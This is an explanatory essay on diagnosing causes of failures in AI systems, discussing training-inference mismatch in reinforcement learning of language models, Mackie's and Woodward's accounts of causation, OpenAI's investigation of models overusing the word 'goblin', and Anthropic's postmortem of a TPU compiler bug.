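The training runs used 1,460 maths questions that the model had answered correctly in 20% to 80% of 40 attempts. The model could already answer each question some of the time, so a sound training method should teach it to get nearly all of them right. The runs used GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several answers to the same question, in two software frameworks.

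| Format and correction | Best accuracy on the training questions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, no correction | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| BF16, capped ratio for each token | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| BF16, answers with large ratios discarded | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16 | 99% | Stable |

FP16 also kept training stable for OctoThinker-3B, which became unstable in BF16 after about 150 steps, and for a version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B that collapsed in BF16 after about 600.

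The smaller mismatch is the best explanation for why switching both engines to FP16 helps, because the alternatives are unlikely. FP16 also makes the gradients more accurate, but the run became fully stable without that gain when Qi and colleagues left the training engine in BF16 and moved only the inference engine to FP32, a 32-bit format. FP16 is also unlikely to help by making the model's answers more precise, since the untrained model scored about the same on AIME 2024, a maths competition, in BF16 (29.9%) and in FP16 (30.9%). Qi and colleagues recommend FP16 rather than FP32 inference because generating text in FP32 took nearly three times as long.

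### Smaller updates

Four months later, *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a collapse that FP16 did not prevent. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base in BF16 on about 13,000 maths problems, and around step 300 its accuracy collapsed as the mismatch rose. Training in FP16 collapsed in a similar way. Of the several corrections they tried based on the importance ratio, only a cap on each token's ratio prevented the collapse. Most of the others delayed it but made it more severe. A cap of this kind had failed in Qi and colleagues' test.

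Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, did work. Reducing it from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch small. Such a low rate wastes time early in training, so Zhang and colleagues designed a schedule that starts at the higher rate and halves it at regular intervals.

The first cut was timed by the length of the model's answers. Around step 110, the average length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. The bias in the gradient is provably at most a constant times the square of the length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold, though the actual bias may grow less. Making the first cut at step 125 or 204 kept the run stable, but waiting until step 250 only delayed the collapse. The schedule also stabilised a run of Qwen3-8B-Base and the FP16 run. Training on a quarter of the problems did not make the collapse happen sooner, so repeated data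 probably wasn't the cause.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is a failure of optimisation that grows with gradient noise, not a fixed numerical error. They suggest that training moves the weights into regions where small rounding errors have larger effects.

The learning-rate result shows that the mismatch depends on how training proceeds. It doesn't show that the mismatch is harmless, because a cause can have causes of its own. The lower rate could also have prevented the collapse without acting through the mismatch, which would break one of Woodward's conditions for an intervention. An inequality in Zhang and colleagues' appendix shows how. If η is the learning rate, g the correct gradient, b the bias, V the variance of the gradient estimate, and L a measure of how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, the expected improvement from one step is at least

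η(1 − Lη/2)‖g‖² + η(1 − Lη) g·b − (Lη²/2)(V + ‖b‖²).

The first term is useful progress, the second is the direct effect of the bias, and the third is a penalty for noise and bias. Cutting η to a tenth cuts the first two terms to about a tenth and the third to a hundredth. Much of V comes from the random choice of prompts and answers and would remain even if the engines agreed perfectly. A lower learning rate would therefore help a run whether it was failing from ordinary noise, mismatch or both. The engineer's attempt to stop repetition by truncating long inputs was similar, because it changed the suspected cause and another possible cause together.

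The inequality also suggests that a lower learning rate might only postpone some collapses. If the bias consistently works against progress, cutting the rate tenfold shrinks both by the same factor, so the run follows much the same path ten times more slowly. A collapse at step 300 would come near step 3,000. Zhang and colleagues argue that the slower run did not simply repeat the faster one at a lower speed, because it had a sudden surge around step 1,500. That is some evidence of a different path, but continuing the run well past step 3,000 would be a better test.

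The FP16 collapse is also weaker evidence against the mismatch as the cause than it first appears. FP16 only reduces the mismatch, and the remainder may still be enough to cause a collapse in a long run with long answers. FP16 can also cause other problems, because numbers above about 66,000 exceed its range.

### Removing the mismatch altogether

Neither experiment removed the mismatch completely. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* removes it with VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. VeXact uses the same model code and *kernels*, the small programs that run on the graphics chip, and it fixes the order of every sum. Both engines therefore make identical rounding errors, so VeXact doesn't need finer rounding.

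The researchers first compared VeXact with vLLM using REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update from each batch of answers. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. With vLLM, the model improved until about step 280 and then got worse.

| Inference engine | Training reward | Score on AIME 2024 |
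|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, on the 1,460 questions from Qi and colleagues' test. The training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM in its usual configuration, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to nearly zero after about step 1,665. Training was also more stable with VeXact when they tried two other random seeds, another set of problems and a Llama 3.2 model.

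This is the most direct evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse. The model, data and algorithm stayed the same, and the run failed only when the engines disagreed. VeXact's developers say the mismatch was the only difference between the runs. That may be slightly too strong, because making the engines agree meant installing VeXact's kernels in the training engine, which could also have changed the training calculations. A stricter control would keep those kernels and add an artificial mismatch.

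The result also qualifies the claim that BF16 is the root cause. As with the AND gate in the poisoning example, the mismatch requires two conditions together: rounding and a difference in how the engines calculate. Finer rounding reduces the mismatch, while identical calculations remove it. A team that can change only the number format may reasonably call BF16 the root cause, while a team that can rewrite the inference engine may choose the difference between the engines.

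VeXact also helped to explain why two common versions of GRPO fail. GRPO makes several updates from each batch, so it compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer. In one version, the training engine recalculates the old probability. This ignores the mismatch between the engines and distorts the update, in different ways for good and bad answers. In the other version, the inference engine supplies the old probability. This avoids the distortion, but the update still improves the training engine's version of the model, and the inference engine's version may not improve too. During the first ten steps of a small test, 17.3% of tokens became less likely when the answer had scored well or more likely when it had scored badly, compared with none when using VeXact.

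In the run that recalculated the old probabilities, the usual measures of how far the model had moved stayed close to those of the VeXact run for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. Flat readings on these measures therefore don't show that the mismatch is harmless. For the same reason, the fact that mismatch and failure rose together in Zhang and colleagues' run is weak evidence about which came first.

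The researchers also tested whether corrections could work as well as removing the mismatch. Capping each token's ratio and discarding answers with a large total mismatch nearly matched the VeXact run. This fits the view that the mismatch acts by distorting the gradient. But the study included no FP16 runs and did not vary the learning rate, so it doesn't show whether VeXact would have kept Zhang and colleagues' run from collapsing.

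### Where the largest disagreements arise

*Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures the sources of the mismatch. It compares a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, with a *dense* model, Qwen1.5-14B, which uses all its weights for every token. For each model, the engines loaded the same weights and processed the same text at 6,000 positions.

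| | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical spread of the logit differences | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| Differences above 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Largest difference | 1.00 | 10.47 |

The differences in the dense model were about what BF16 rounding would produce. In the mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding error can change which experts a layer selects, and that change affects every later layer. The engines selected different experts in an average of 3.69 of the 24 layers, and their selections matched in every layer at only 8% of positions. The share of differences above 0.5 rose from 4.5% where the selections matched in every layer to 18.5% where they differed in seven or more.

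Yu and colleagues point out that this comparison is observational. A position where the model is nearly undecided between experts may be unusual in other ways. Even where the engines chose the same experts in every layer, the spread was three times that of the dense model. Disagreements earlier in the text might explain this, but only 0.25% of tokens came after text with no recorded disagreement. To find out how much expert selection contributes, researchers would have to force both engines to use the same experts and measure the mismatch again.

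Yu and colleagues also trained three mixture-of-experts models on primary-school maths problems, with three random seeds each. FP16 barely changed the average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Model | BF16, no correction | FP16 | New correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 30.99% | 31.02% | 34.78% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.83% | 36.07% | 37.16% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.26% | 68.53% | 69.88% |

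This result doesn't contradict Qi and colleagues' finding that FP16 kept Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base more stable. Yu and colleagues' runs lasted only 87 steps, with answers of at most 1,024 tokens, and the uncorrected runs did not collapse. FP16 may still prevent a collapse later in training, for example at step 300, even if it doesn't raise accuracy by step 87.

The new correction uses a formula for how the mismatch affects a token's ratio. If p is the training engine's probability for the token, q the inference engine's, and ε the difference between their log-odds, then

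p/q = p + (1 − p)e^ε.

A disagreement of a given size therefore changes the ratio a lot when the model is unsure of the token and hardly at all when it is confident. A fixed cap mostly affects uncertain tokens, so Yu and colleagues use a cap that becomes stricter as confidence rises.

How well a correction works depends heavily on its details. On the smallest model, a fixed cap of 2 gave an average accuracy of 31.4%, close to the result without correction, while a cap of 1.13 ruined training and gave 8.9%. The new correction altered about as many tokens as the cap of 1.13 but gave 34.8%. So when a correction fails to stop a run from collapsing, as most did for Zhang and colleagues, the correction itself may be at fault, and the failure is only weak evidence that the mismatch is not a cause.

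The runs that learned most also had the largest disagreements between the engines. On the same model, the largest log ratio in a batch was typically about 9.5 without correction and 27 with the new correction. Some of the disagreement came from answers generated with slightly older weights, but Yu and colleagues also link its growth to the model becoming more certain of its choices. If they are right, successful learning can also increase the mismatch, and a large mismatch does limited harm if the update handles it well.

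Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy*, conclude that training tolerates a small mismatch, which may therefore not be worth removing. They penalised the model for using tokens on which the engines disagreed, without changing the engines themselves. The penalty prevented collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model but slowed early learning and lowered final performance. Performance improved when they penalised only mismatch above a threshold, and fell again when they set the threshold too high. However, the penalty changes which answers the training favours as well as how closely the engines agree.

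### One loop and several places to break it

Each explanation implies a different causal graph.

| Source | Implied graph |
|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Coarse rounding → mismatch → biased gradient → collapse |
| Zhang and colleagues | Large, noisy updates → sensitive weights → mismatch and collapse |
| VeXact's developers | Different calculations in the two engines → mismatch → distorted updates → collapse |
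| Yu and colleagues | Rounding → different experts → very large mismatches → unstable corrections |

These graphs can all be parts of one loop. The mismatch at one step distorts the update, the update moves the weights, and the new weights may magnify rounding errors more, which increases the mismatch at the next step. FP16 reduces the mismatch and VeXact removes it. Importance ratios reduce how much the mismatch distorts the update, and the learning rate controls how far the update moves the weights. Weakening any of these effects enough could prevent a collapse, so several groups can each report a successful fix without having found the only cause.

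A made-up model illustrates what such a loop predicts. Let s measure how strongly the current weights magnify rounding errors. Suppose that at the usual learning rate in BF16, the mismatch increases s by 5% per step, while the rest of training reduces it by 1%. Both changes are proportional to the learning rate, and the increase is also proportional to the size of the rounding errors.

| Change to the run | Change in s per step | Result |
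|---|---|---|
| None | +4% | 100 times larger after about 117 steps |
| Mismatch 24 times smaller | −0.8% | Shrinks |
| Learning rate 10 times lower | +0.4% | 100 times larger after about 1,150 steps |
| No mismatch | −1% | Shrinks |

In this model, FP16 prevents the collapse and a lower learning rate only postpones it. Zhang and colleagues found that FP16 did not prevent the collapse and a lower rate kept the run stable, so a loop of this kind can't explain their results by itself. FP16 may have reduced the mismatch in their system by much less than the factor of 24 that Qi and colleagues measured, or it may have introduced another problem, such as numbers outside its range. The lower learning rate may also have worked mainly by reducing the penalty for noise. That penalty falls with the square of the rate, and the invented model doesn't include it. This last explanation fits Zhang and colleagues'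 own account best, but their experiments don't rule out the others.

The evidence supports each claim in some settings and leaves it open in others.

| Claim | Supported in | Doubtful or untested in |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 prevents collapse | Qi and colleagues' runs, on models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters | Zhang and colleagues' FP16 run, which collapsed |
| A lower learning rate prevents collapse | Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base | Much longer runs, and the runs that VeXact stabilised |
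| Removing the mismatch prevents collapse | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and a Llama 3.2 model | Zhang and colleagues' runs |
| Rounding alone explains the size of the mismatch | The dense model that Yu and colleagues measured | Mixture-of-experts models, where changes of expert probably magnify it |

Nearly all of this evidence comes from maths problems. Whichever explanation is right, it may not apply to agents that use tools, or to systems whose inference engine often uses old weights.

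### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The most useful next step would be to repeat Zhang and colleagues' run of Qwen3-4B-Base using VeXact, keeping the learning rate at 10⁻⁶. If the run still collapses around step 300, the mismatch wasn't necessary for that collapse. A second test would lower the rate to 10⁻⁷ but artificially raise the mismatch to its level just before the original run failed, so that the lower rate couldn't have an effect by reducing the mismatch. Together, the two tests would distinguish four explanations.

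| What causes the collapse | No mismatch, usual learning rate | Added mismatch, lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, whatever the learning rate | Stable | Collapses |
| Large, noisy updates, with mismatch as a symptom | Collapses | Stable |
| Mismatch and large updates, both necessary | Stable | Stable |
| Either one alone | Collapses | Collapses |

Removing the mismatch kept training stable in the settings where VeXact's developers tested VeXact, so only the first and third rows remain possible there. All four rows remain possible for Zhang and colleagues' run.

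The added mismatch should resemble natural mismatch, which is mostly tiny differences with a few very large ones, because uniform noise of the same average size might have a different effect. Adding the same mismatch to the VeXact run at the usual learning rate would show whether it is strong enough to cause a collapse. If it isn't, a stable run at the lower rate would prove little. The runs at the lower rate should continue well past step 3,000 so a postponed collapse has time to appear. Each condition also needs several random seeds, because a single run may collapse or survive by chance.

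## Saying where fixing the cause would not help

Switching to FP16 kept Qi and colleagues' training runs stable but did not stop Zhang and colleagues' run from collapsing. The mismatch may still have been a real cause in both cases, if something else was also wrong in Zhang and colleagues' run. But the same defence could be made for any failed fix. An investigator who claims only that C is the root cause can count a successful fix as confirmation and blame a failed one on "another factor".

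A *scope statement* is the part of a causal claim that specifies in which cases fixing the cause will help and in which it will not. An investigator who writes one before trying the fix can be wrong if the fix fails where it should have worked, or if it works where it should have done nothing. An unexpected success is also a problem because it suggests that the fix works for some reason other than the one the investigator gave.

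### Two hundred failures

Suppose a team runs a system 1,000 times and 200 of the runs fail. The team suspects two causes, C and D, and re-runs every failed case three times, once without C, once without D and once without either. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the same case always gives the same result.

| Causes present | Failures | Left after fixing C | Left after fixing D |
|---|---|---|---|
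| C alone | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| C and D, each sufficient | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| D alone | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 80 | 150 |

Of the 200 failures, 150 (75%) have cause C, but fixing C alone removes only 120 (60%). Cause D is present in 80 (40%), and fixing it alone removes 50 (25%). Fixing both removes all 200, which is 30 more than the sum of the separate fixes, because 30 failures have both causes and remain until both are fixed.

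The share of failures that a fix removes is

share removed = [P(F) − P(F | do(no C))] / P(F) = (0.20 − 0.08) / 0.20 = 60%.

A team that has not yet built the fix can estimate this share from its parts:

share removed = p(1 − b)e − n,

where p is the share of failures in which C is present, b is the share of those that also have a backup cause, e is the share of the rest in which the fix works as intended, and n is the number of new failures that the fix creates, divided by the original number. In the example, this gives 0.75 × 0.8 × 1 − 0 = 60%. If the fix takes effect only 90% of the time and breaks ten runs that used to succeed, the share drops to 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 49%.

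A drop of the predicted size is still weak evidence that C caused the failures. Suppose the team's fix does nothing, but it goes live alongside an update that sends a random 60% of runs to a stronger model that never fails.

| Causes present | Failures before | Predicted after fixing C | Actual, with the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | 120 | 0 | 48 |
| C and D | 30 | 30 | 12 |
| D alone | 50 | 50 | 20 |
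| Total | 200 | 80 | 80 |

Every row contradicts the prediction, even though the total matches it exactly. The row for D alone is the most useful because those runs contain no C to fix. Any improvement there must come from something else, so these runs serve as a control that takes no extra work. An improvement only in the runs with both causes would instead suggest that D was not sufficient without C.

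### The conditions a cause depends on

A diagnosis needs to state where fixing the cause would not help, because most causes produce their effects only under certain conditions. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) asks what investigators mean when they conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. They know that the short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. They also know that it was not sufficient, since nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right place.

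Mackie's answer is that the short circuit belonged to a set of conditions that were sufficient together, and that the rest of the set would not have started the fire without it. If A is the short circuit, X the other conditions in its set, and Y every other way for the house to catch fire, then a fire breaks out exactly when

(A and X) or Y.

He calls A an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Saying that A caused the fire usually implies that A is at least an INUS condition, that A and X were present, and that nothing in Y was present.

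Removing A would have saved the house only if nothing in Y was present. In the invented example, D belongs to Y when the team is considering C. D was present in the 30 failures with both causes, so fixing C alone would not have prevented them. Mackie's example of such a case is a barn struck by lightning just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette into its straw. He thinks people would hesitate to call either one the cause, and that the ordinary concept of causation doesn't settle the matter. A team can write a scope statement without settling it, because the statement only has to predict that removing the cigarette will not save the barn.

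Background conditions matter because they suggest other fixes. A sprinkler would have prevented the fire without anyone touching the wiring, and it might also have put out a fire from the oil stove. Fixing a background condition can therefore prevent more kinds of failure than fixing what people call the cause.

Mackie also argues that a causal claim is incomplete until it specifies a *causal field*, the range of cases within which the cause is supposed to make the difference. If we ask why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier in his life, the answer may be that he was exposed to radiation. But radiation can't explain why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not.

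### When the right fix leaves the failure in place

A team can correctly identify a cause, fix it, and still see the failure. This can happen in at least five ways, and each implies something else the team can check.

| Why the failure remains | Example | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| A backup cause | C and D are both present, or another part of a network takes over | Removing both causes stops the failure |
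| A later bottleneck | Search now finds the right document, but the reading stage misses the fact | The repaired part's own output has improved |
| The failure sustains itself | New wiring does not put out a fire | Cases that begin after the fix succeed, while older ones keep failing |
| The fix exposes a hidden fault | Engineers remove a workaround along with the bug it was written for | The remaining failures began with the fix, and undoing it stops them |
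| The conditions are new | A fix tested on short inputs fails on long ones | The fix still works under the original conditions |

An engineer whose fix has failed can always choose one of these explanations, but the last column shows how that explanation could prove wrong. If the engineer blames a backup cause and the failure continues after both causes are removed, the explanation was wrong. If nobody can find the backup cause, the simplest conclusion is that the team fixed something that was not a cause.

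When a failure sustains itself, both the original cause and the effects it has already produced need fixing. A programming agent that no longer makes a certain mistake will still struggle in a repository full of its old mistakes. A team that tests only on existing cases will think that fixing the cause was useless.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless but persistent failure that may have sustained itself in this way. The company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar, and OpenAI checked for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

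The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful with language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of all other responses combined. If the word had just been popular on the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

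OpenAI then looked at reinforcement learning, comparing outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not the ones elsewhere, since the reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training with and without those instructions, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concluded that the habit had spread from Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour, and proposed a loop that could strengthen it. In this loop, the reward makes goblins more frequent in the model's outputs, some of these outputs become examples for later training, and the model trained on them uses the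 word even more. GPT-5.5's training examples mentioned goblins and gremlins many times, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. But GPT-5.5, which launched without that personality, mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 had.

This is hard to reconcile with the unqualified claim that the Nerdy personality caused the goblins. Mackie's idea of causal fields resolves the apparent contradiction by separating two questions. The first is why some GPT-5.4 responses mention goblins when others don't, and the Nerdy instructions explain much of that difference. The second is why newer models mention goblins more than older ones, which only something in training can explain. Retiring the personality changed the instructions in the product but not how OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5, because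 that training had started before the investigators found the reward.

A scope statement for Nerdy's retirement could have included an estimate of its effect. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned as rarely as everyone else did, total mentions should have fallen by about 66%. The retirement should not have changed anything for other users or helped models trained on the old examples.

OpenAI's explanation combines results from changes it made with conclusions it drew from patterns, and the two deserve different amounts of trust.

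| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy option brought out the habit in GPT-5.4 | Mentions fell after OpenAI retired it | Intervention, though without a parallel group that kept the option |
| The reward favoured creature words | Higher scores than other outputs for the same task | Comparison of existing outputs |
| The habit spread from Nerdy training to other responses | Mentions rose in parallel with and without the instructions | Inference |
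| Reused outputs strengthened the habit | Many creatures in GPT-5.5's training examples | Inference |
| Removing the reward and filtering the examples will end it | OpenAI made both changes but gives no measured result | Prediction |

The comparison of scores holds the task constant but not the style. Outputs with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness rather than the word. OpenAI could easily test this by replacing only the word "goblin" with a duller one in the same outputs and scoring them again. Either way, the reward would make goblins more common, since training reinforces whatever high-scoring outputs contain. But if it favours playfulness in general, another verbal habit could spread even after every creature is deleted from the training examples.

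The parallel rise is weaker evidence for transfer than it seems, because goblin mentions would also rise with and without the Nerdy instructions if some other part of training was making the model more whimsical. OpenAI's explanation is still more plausible, since the company has found a reward that encourages these mentions. To confirm it, someone would have to train a copy of the model without that reward and see whether goblins still became more common in ordinary responses.

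OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the examples at the same time. That makes sense if the aim is to get rid of goblins, but if they later became less common, it would be unclear which change was responsible. The most informative run would remove the reward and keep the unfiltered examples. If the goblins continued, that would show the loop can sustain itself without the reward that started it.

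Either repair would have come too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming assistant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the model not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. The instruction can suppress the word but leaves the learned tendency in place. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone can run the same requests with and without it and measure how strong the tendency still is.

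### A workaround that hid a second bug

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Each shows a different limit on what one fix could have achieved.

Starting on 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the error much more frequent, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The traffic change was an INUS condition of that peak, and would have been harmless without the routing error. Anthropic fixed the routing error. Undoing the traffic change instead would probably have brought the share of misrouted requests back towards 0.8% rather than to zero.

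On 25 August, a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, caused Claude to insert Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. Anthropic reversed it on 2 September. The fix worked, but it could not help people whose requests were still going to the wrong servers, because the corrected routing only began to reach users on 4 September. The total number of complaints would have been a poor measure of whether either fix had worked.

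The compiler bug had a longer history. The temperature setting controls how randomly Claude picks each token from the likelier ones, and at zero Claude should always pick the most probable token. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped that token when the temperature was zero, and engineers added a workaround.

They later traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, could carry out some steps in a 32-bit format to save time. Two steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token could be lost. In late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th), engineers released code that fixed the mismatch. They removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the root cause.

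Some models then began to produce worse answers. To save time, the software used a method called approximate top-k to find the most probable tokens. The method should have been inaccurate only about very unlikely tokens, but a compiler bug that the workaround had masked sometimes made it return completely wrong results.

| Period | Rounding disagreement | Faulty top-k search | Workaround | Dropped tokens |
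|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the workaround | Present | Unknown | None | Sometimes, at temperature zero |
| December 2024 to August 2025 | Present | Present but hidden | In place | None reported |
| After the August release | Fixed | Exposed | Removed | With certain batch sizes and model configurations |
| After the final repair | Fixed | Replaced by an exact search | Not needed | Resolved, according to Anthropic |

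The engineers were right that the rounding disagreement could drop the best token, but they wrongly assumed that the workaround protected against nothing else. Removing a workaround tests that assumption, and the result is much easier to interpret if nothing else changes at the same time. If Anthropic had released the rounding fix first and removed the workaround a week later, the bad answers would have started with the removal. That would have pointed to a second fault that the workaround had been hiding, whereas making both changes together left open whether the new code was defective.

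Testing beforehand might not have caught the bug. Whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's usual evaluations also did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

Anthropic is careful about how far its diagnosis extends. It confirmed the bug for Haiku 3.5 and reversed the release there on 4 September. For Opus 3, it had only user complaints consistent with the bug, and it reversed the release on 12 September. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the release there as a precaution. The evidence for the top-k fault itself is stronger than a reversal alone would provide, because engineers reproduced the fault in a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on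 ordinary processors.

### The range over which a claim holds

The failing batch sizes lay outside the range in which Anthropic's engineers had good reason to trust their fix. Philosophers can describe such limits without giving up the causal claim. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) calls a relationship *invariant* if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on its variables. Its *domain of invariance* is the set of changes under which it holds. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, correctly predicts how heating a gas in a sealed container will change its pressure. The law fails at extremely high pressures, where the forces between molecules become important, but it still explains what happens at ordinary ones.

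Invariance comes in degrees, and Woodward distinguishes two kinds of change under which a relationship can continue to hold. The first is a change in background conditions, and holding under it can be trivial. If every coin in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day is a dime, that stays true wherever Mars is and whoever leads China. The second is an intervention on the variables in the relationship. Putting a penny in Clinton's pocket does not turn it into a dime, so being in the pocket doesn't cause a coin to be a dime.

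A team can make the same mistake with a list of conditions. If repetition accompanies wrong answers in six languages, on four servers and in three versions of a product, input length may be affecting both in every setting. The list becomes informative once the team suppresses repetition in each setting and checks the error rate.

An intervention may help only up to a point, even when it addresses a real cause. In the invented example of the repetitive model, shortening long inputs to about 200 words might reduce errors, but shortening them further might increase errors by removing facts the model needs. Length would still cause errors in the longer inputs. A team that has tested only one shorter length doesn't know where the benefit stops.

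Woodward also distinguishes invariance from what he calls scope, meaning how many kinds of system a relationship applies to. A formula for how hard one type of spring pulls back may be useless for every other type, yet hold reliably however far someone stretches that spring within reason. A causal claim about a single model can likewise be an excellent explanation of that model's failures. It needs a narrow scope statement, but testing it on ten more models would not make it a better explanation of the first. (A scope statement, as defined here, should cover both the systems a claim applies to and the changes it survives.)

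### Writing the whole claim

A complete claim needs three kinds of case, because a case in which the fix should do nothing is different from one that nobody has tested:

Changing C lowers the rate of F from r₀ to r₁ in cases of kind H but, because of B, has no effect in cases of kind N. Nobody has tested this in cases of kind U.

It should also include the result that would refute it and the evidence so far. The claim about the goblins might look like the example below, though OpenAI did not write anything this specific and some of the predictions go beyond its account.

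| Part of the claim | The goblin case |
|---|---|
| Failure | A response mentions a goblin or gremlin when the user has not raised the subject |
| Cause and change | The Nerdy reward favours such responses, so remove it before training starts |
| Where this should help | New models whose training examples have also been filtered, which should mention the creatures about as rarely as models did before GPT-5.1 |
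| Where it should do nothing | Models already trained, such as GPT-5.5, and new models that learn from unfiltered outputs, because those outputs keep the habit going |
| Untested | Other rewards for playful language, and other verbal habits |
| What would refute it | A new model with both changes mentions the creatures as often as GPT-5.5, or one trained on unfiltered outputs without the reward hardly mentions them |
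| Evidence so far | An intervention on the product, with comparisons and inferences about training |

The two refuting results would count against different parts of the claim. If goblins persist after both changes, the reward and the reused examples are not enough to explain them. If they disappear without filtering, the reward may well have been the cause, but the loop could not sustain itself. OpenAI could then skip the filtering next time and avoid the risk of deleting legitimate mentions of frogs.

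### Exceptions nobody has thought of

One objection is that nobody can list every case in which a fix would fail. Anthropic's engineers, for example, could not have named a compiler bug they had never seen. In Mackie's extreme version of the problem, investigators describing a condition that guaranteed the house fire would have to add that no nuclear explosion destroyed the earth just after the short circuit, and the list of such exclusions would never end.

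He replies that most such events fall outside the causal field. The question was why this house caught fire on this occasion and not on others, and a nuclear explosion would end the situation the question was about. He adds that someone can know a causal claim is true without being able to fill in the details of X and Y, much as one can know that somebody is at the door without knowing who. For example, people know that sweets cause tooth decay but can't fully specify the other conditions required.

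Woodward makes a similar point about physics. Scientists used Maxwell's equations, the classical laws of electricity and magnetism, to explain things long before they could say where the equations break down. He also argues that adding a boundary to a law doesn't necessarily improve the explanation. General relativity probably fails at extremely small distances. Restricting the theory to larger distances makes it more accurate but adds no information about what happens at smaller ones.

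A statement of where a fix doesn't work is much more useful if it includes the reason. "The fix works except on long inputs" gives only the boundary. From "The fix does nothing when D is present, because D is sufficient for the failure," a reader can also tell that the failure will continue until D is addressed too.

Mackie's reply, however, shows only that a claim with gaps can be known to be true. Such a claim is still hard to refute, because an investigator can use the gaps to explain away a failed fix. If X may contain anything, the investigator can always say that some unknown part of X was missing. The three kinds of case are a compromise. The investigator lists the known exceptions and the tested conditions, and marks everything else as unknown. A failure under unknown conditions is then added to the scope statement, while a failure under tested conditions counts against the claim.

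Exceptions also have to be recognisable before the fix is tried. "The fix works unless there is another cause" excludes nothing if the only way to find the other cause is to see the fix fail. An exception discovered afterwards needs a test on fresh cases, as does a prompt line that stands out among 20 removals.

Each exception also reduces the share of failures the fix removes, which a team can calculate with the formula. If the team excludes runs with D, the fix still removes 60% of its failures. If it also has to exclude half of the remaining runs, the fix removes 30%, and D, which nobody had planned to work on, may be nearly as good a target. A list of the batch sizes and configurations in which Anthropic's engineers had tried the new code might not have revealed the bug in advance, but when the complaints arrived, the settings missing from that list would have been the first place to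 look.
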